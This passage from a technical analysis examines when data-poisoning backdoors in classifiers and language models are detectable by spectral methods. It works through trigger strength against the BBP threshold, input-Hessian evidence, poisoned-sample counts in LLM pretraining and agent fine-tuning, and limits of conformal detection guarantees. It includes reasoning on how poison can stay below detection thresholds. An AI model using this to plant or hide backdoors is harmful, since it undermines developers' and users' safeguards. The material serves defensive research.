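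When poison is rare, the output has a standard deviation of about √(γ/(1−γ)). If θ and γ are both small, the average output divided by this standard deviation is close to θ/√γ, the ratio of the spike strength to the BBP threshold. The table gives the share of triggered inputs with a positive output when 1% of the samples are poisoned. Without poison, this share would be 50%.

| Spike strength, as a share of the threshold | 100 samples per dimension | 4 samples per dimension |
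|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 53% |
| 50% | 68% | 64% |
| 100% | 81% | 72% |
| 200% | 94% | 81% |

The poison's effect on the model has no threshold. The regression averages label times input, so the poisoned samples add up along Δ without any search for that direction. The top eigenvector is computed without the labels, and it can follow the most extreme direction of the noise instead of Δ.

This result doesn't carry over directly to real classifiers. The clean labels here are random, so no other feature of an image predicts a label that conflicts with the trigger's. The attack's success also depends on training settings, which don't affect the covariance spectrum of the training images. When Granziol and Flynn poisoned 0.1% of CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 77% of triggered images at one learning rate and on 2% at a third of that rate.

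### The influence of a trigger peaks at a finite strength

In the model of Flynn and colleagues, the clean data do carry a signal. They come from two equally common classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance. The attacker adds a trigger to a fraction ε of the samples, all from the second class, and gives them the first class's label. The classifier is linear with a penalty on large weights, and p and n grow together with p/n fixed. The trigger at test time also stays fixed while its strength in the training data, ‖Δ‖, varies. (Here Δ is the trigger alone, without the difference between the classes.)

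Flynn and colleagues proved that the classifier's weight along the trigger direction peaks at a finite training strength and then declines. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned samples easy to fit, so a small weight is enough. For squared loss, with equal noise variance of 1, more samples than dimensions, a vanishing penalty and a trigger perpendicular to μ, their formula for the peak reduces to

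ε‖Δ‖² = (1+‖μ‖²)/(1+(1−ε)‖μ‖²).

The right side always lies between 1 and 1/(1−ε), so at the peak the trigger adds variance ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² of between 1−ε and 1 along its own direction. With four samples per dimension, the detectability threshold is 0.5, and the most influential trigger adds about twice the variance needed for detection. With about as many samples as dimensions, that variance would be close to the threshold.

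The peak is broad, so a trigger can be much weaker than the peak strength and still have most of the maximum weight. At a fraction x of the peak strength, the formulas of Flynn and colleagues give 2x/(1+x²) of the maximum weight. A trigger at the BBP threshold has x² ≈ √γ, so its weight is 94% of the maximum with four samples per dimension and 57% with a hundred. More data per dimension reduces the influence that poison can have while staying hidden, but only slowly.

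With 5% poison, four samples per dimension, class means 4σ apart and a trigger of length 3.2σ, ε‖Δ‖² is 0.5. The formulas predict that the classifier mislabels 8% of ordinary inputs from the second class and 38% of triggered ones. The full dataset has one outlier, which comes from the two classes. The poison produces none because the weaker of the dataset's two spikes has a strength of 0.45, just under the threshold of 0.5.

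The poison becomes detectable when we examine only the samples with the target label. Within that group, the poisoned samples differ from the rest by both the trigger and the distance between the classes, a total of 5.1σ. This produces a spike of 2.1, above the threshold of 0.67.

Unequal noise weakens the reassurance further. If the trigger lies along an eigenvector of the clean covariance, then at the peak it adds about as much variance as the clean data have in that direction. In the earlier example with clean variances of 0.5 and 1.5, an outlier required a total variance of 2.03. A peak-strength trigger therefore produces an outlier in a high-variance direction, where the total reaches about 3.0, but not in a low-variance direction, where it reaches about 1.0.

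Flynn and colleagues also proved, for squared loss, that a trigger has the most influence along the direction of lowest clean variance. Their tests on a ResNet-18 with two CIFAR-10 classes were consistent with this. The most influential poison is therefore the hardest to see in the raw spectrum, which is the problem whitening is meant to address.

### Working backdoors with little trace in the input Hessian

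Some of the best-known evidence for "invisible" backdoors concerns the input Hessian rather than the data covariance. The input Hessian holds the second derivatives of the model's error with respect to the input, such as an image's pixels, and describes how sharply the error changes as the input changes. An analyst computes it from the trained model, while the data covariance describes how samples vary around their mean. For linear regression, the input Hessian is proportional to ββᵀ. Its one nonzero eigenvalue can grow with the poison, but the BBP threshold does not apply to it.

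The Hessian with respect to the weights, by contrast, is the uncentred data covariance in linear regression. Granziol and Flynn argue that it should show no outlier from targeted poisoning, but they count only how far the poison moves the class means and leave out the variance ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² that the shifted group adds inside its class. That variance can produce an outlier.

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analysed the input Hessian for kernel ridge regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to the training samples and can approximate a very wide neural network. The poisoned samples form a tight cluster that dominates the prediction for triggered inputs. The spike in the input Hessian is then proportional to the square of the attack's effect, so an attack with a tenth of the effect produces a spike a hundredth the size.

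The constant of proportionality can also be close to zero. With a bell-shaped similarity function, the poison adds a bump to the model's output, centred on the poisoned samples. A triggered input near the top of the bump gets the attacker's answer, but the slope there is almost zero. This does not happen with a linear model, because its output has the same slope everywhere.

Granziol tested the prediction on 110-layer image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As the poison rate rose, attacks became effective before the top eigenvector of the input Hessian began to resemble the trigger. In some runs, the resemblance faded at higher rates while the attack kept working. Granziol and Flynn had seen a similar gap on CIFAR-10.

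Part of the poison's trace appeared in eigenvectors below the first. In CIFAR-10 runs that penalized sensitivity to the input, the eigenvector most like the trigger was the third at 0.8% poison, the second at 1% and the first at 2%. At 1%, its overlap with the trigger was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match, so an analyst who looked only at the first eigenvector would have missed it.

These experiments measure the model's sensitivity, so they don't test the BBP threshold. More direct evidence comes from the SPECTRE comparison described earlier, in which the top direction of the data's covariance identified none of the 125 poisoned images that had planted a working backdoor.

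Granziol measured distances that affect the size of the covariance spike. In the last layer before the output, with 1% poison, the triggered images from each of the other classes had a mean 1.1 to 1.8 units from the target class's clean mean. Without the trigger, those classes' means were 5.1 to 6.2 units away. The spike depends on the squared separation, so in a class-by-class test at this layer it would be roughly a tenth or less of what it would be if the same images had stayed near their original classes. The backdoor works by making triggered images look like the target class, so this layer may be a poor place to look for them.

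### A fixed number of poisoned samples

In the regression model, adding clean data dilutes the poison's effect. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found almost no such dilution in language models. They trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the poisoned share of the largest model's training text was less than a twentieth of the smallest model's. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

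In later studies, the number of poisoned examples also matters, but how many are needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make an AI agent issue hidden tool calls, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, and success became common at about 1,000. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which trained small sets of added weights, 23 poisoned examples were enough for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 15 or fewer were enough for a 7-billion-parameter model.

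A fixed number of poisoned examples is harder to detect in a larger dataset, because the separation needed for an outlier grows with the fourth root of the number of samples. The table applies the threshold to these experiments, assuming equal noise, a 4,096-dimensional representation with one vector per example and, for pretraining, clean documents as long as the poisoned ones (about 1,680 tokens).

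| Experiment | Poison count | Total samples | Least separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an agent | 1,000 | 4,181 | 2.3σ |
| Training a small set of added weights | 23 | about 550 | 8.2σ |
| Pretraining, 600 million parameters | 250 | about 7 million | 26σ |
| Pretraining, 13 billion parameters | 250 | about 155 million | 56σ |

In the largest pretraining run, the poison would have to be shifted almost as far as a clean sample typically lies from the mean (64σ) to produce an outlier, and the length and pairwise tests would still require a shift of about 24σ. Nobody has reported the actual separation in these experiments, so we don't know whether the poison was visible. But the backdoor worked equally well at 7 million and 155 million documents, while the separation needed to detect the poison doubled. A spectrum without a spike is therefore very weak evidence that the model has no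 backdoor when the spectrum comes from pretraining data, but much better evidence when it comes from a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples.

Granziol's kernel model suggests one reason why dilution may fail. The effect of m poisoned samples is proportional to m/(nλ + cm), where λ sets the penalty on complex solutions and c is a constant. Clean samples enter only through nλ, because they are too unlike the triggered input to influence the prediction there. If the total penalty nλ stays fixed as the dataset grows, the effect depends only on m. In linear regression, by contrast, every clean sample helps determine the weight along Δ. Whether the kernel model explains the language-model results is an open question, and Souly and colleagues point instead to larger models learning from fewer examples.

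Later training also changes the poison's effect, even though the pretraining data stay the same. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor, but they did not test whether one would survive realistic safety training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied poison that makes a model favour one answer over another, with no trigger. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also found that sensitivity to poison changed with model size and over the course of training.

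### The claim that effective poisoning is always detectable

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that a defender can always detect effective poisoning of a dataset. If they are right in general, a defender need not worry about harmful poison that stays hidden.

The test uses conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of plausible labels for each input instead of a single label. A label stays in the set if the input with that label looks no stranger than most of the reference data. The defender trains one model on data known to be clean and another on the suspect data, then gives both models the same input. If the two sets share no labels, the test flags the input. For two clean, independent datasets and a 5% cutoff, the test should flag at most 9.75% of new inputs.

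The guarantee follows almost directly from how Esfandiari and colleagues define an effective attack. On a triggered input, the clean model must reject the attacker's label and the poisoned model must accept that label alone. The two sets are then disjoint by definition. The result is correct, but it requires a good deal from the defender:

- a trusted dataset large enough to train a comparison model;
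- a task with a finite set of labels, which excludes ordinary text generation;
- inputs that contain the trigger, since the two models may agree on everything else.

The theorem also covers only attacks that alter existing samples, not those that add new ones. It doesn't contradict the BBP threshold, which applies to an analyst who has neither clean data nor the trigger. It is consistent with Khaddaj and colleagues' conclusion that detection needs assumptions, because a trusted dataset is a strong assumption.

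The experiments fit this reading. Esfandiari and colleagues tested 500 triggered and 500 clean images at several poison rates. When the CIFAR-10 attack succeeded on 98% of triggered images, the test missed 6% of them. When it succeeded on 69%, the test missed 48%. At the lowest poison rate for traffic signs, where the attack almost never worked, the test missed nearly all the triggered images. False alarms stayed below 2% throughout. The test measures whether the attack works on the inputs it is given, which makes it useful for screening inputs to a deployed model. An analyst who has only the training data can't use it to show that the data are clean.

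*RPP* (2026) gives a more limited guarantee for image classifiers, covering only triggers above a certain size. For smaller triggers, it relies on experiments in which attacks at the same poison rate were hard to keep effective. An analyst can't extend these results to attacks outside the experiments or to a different test, such as the top eigenvalue.
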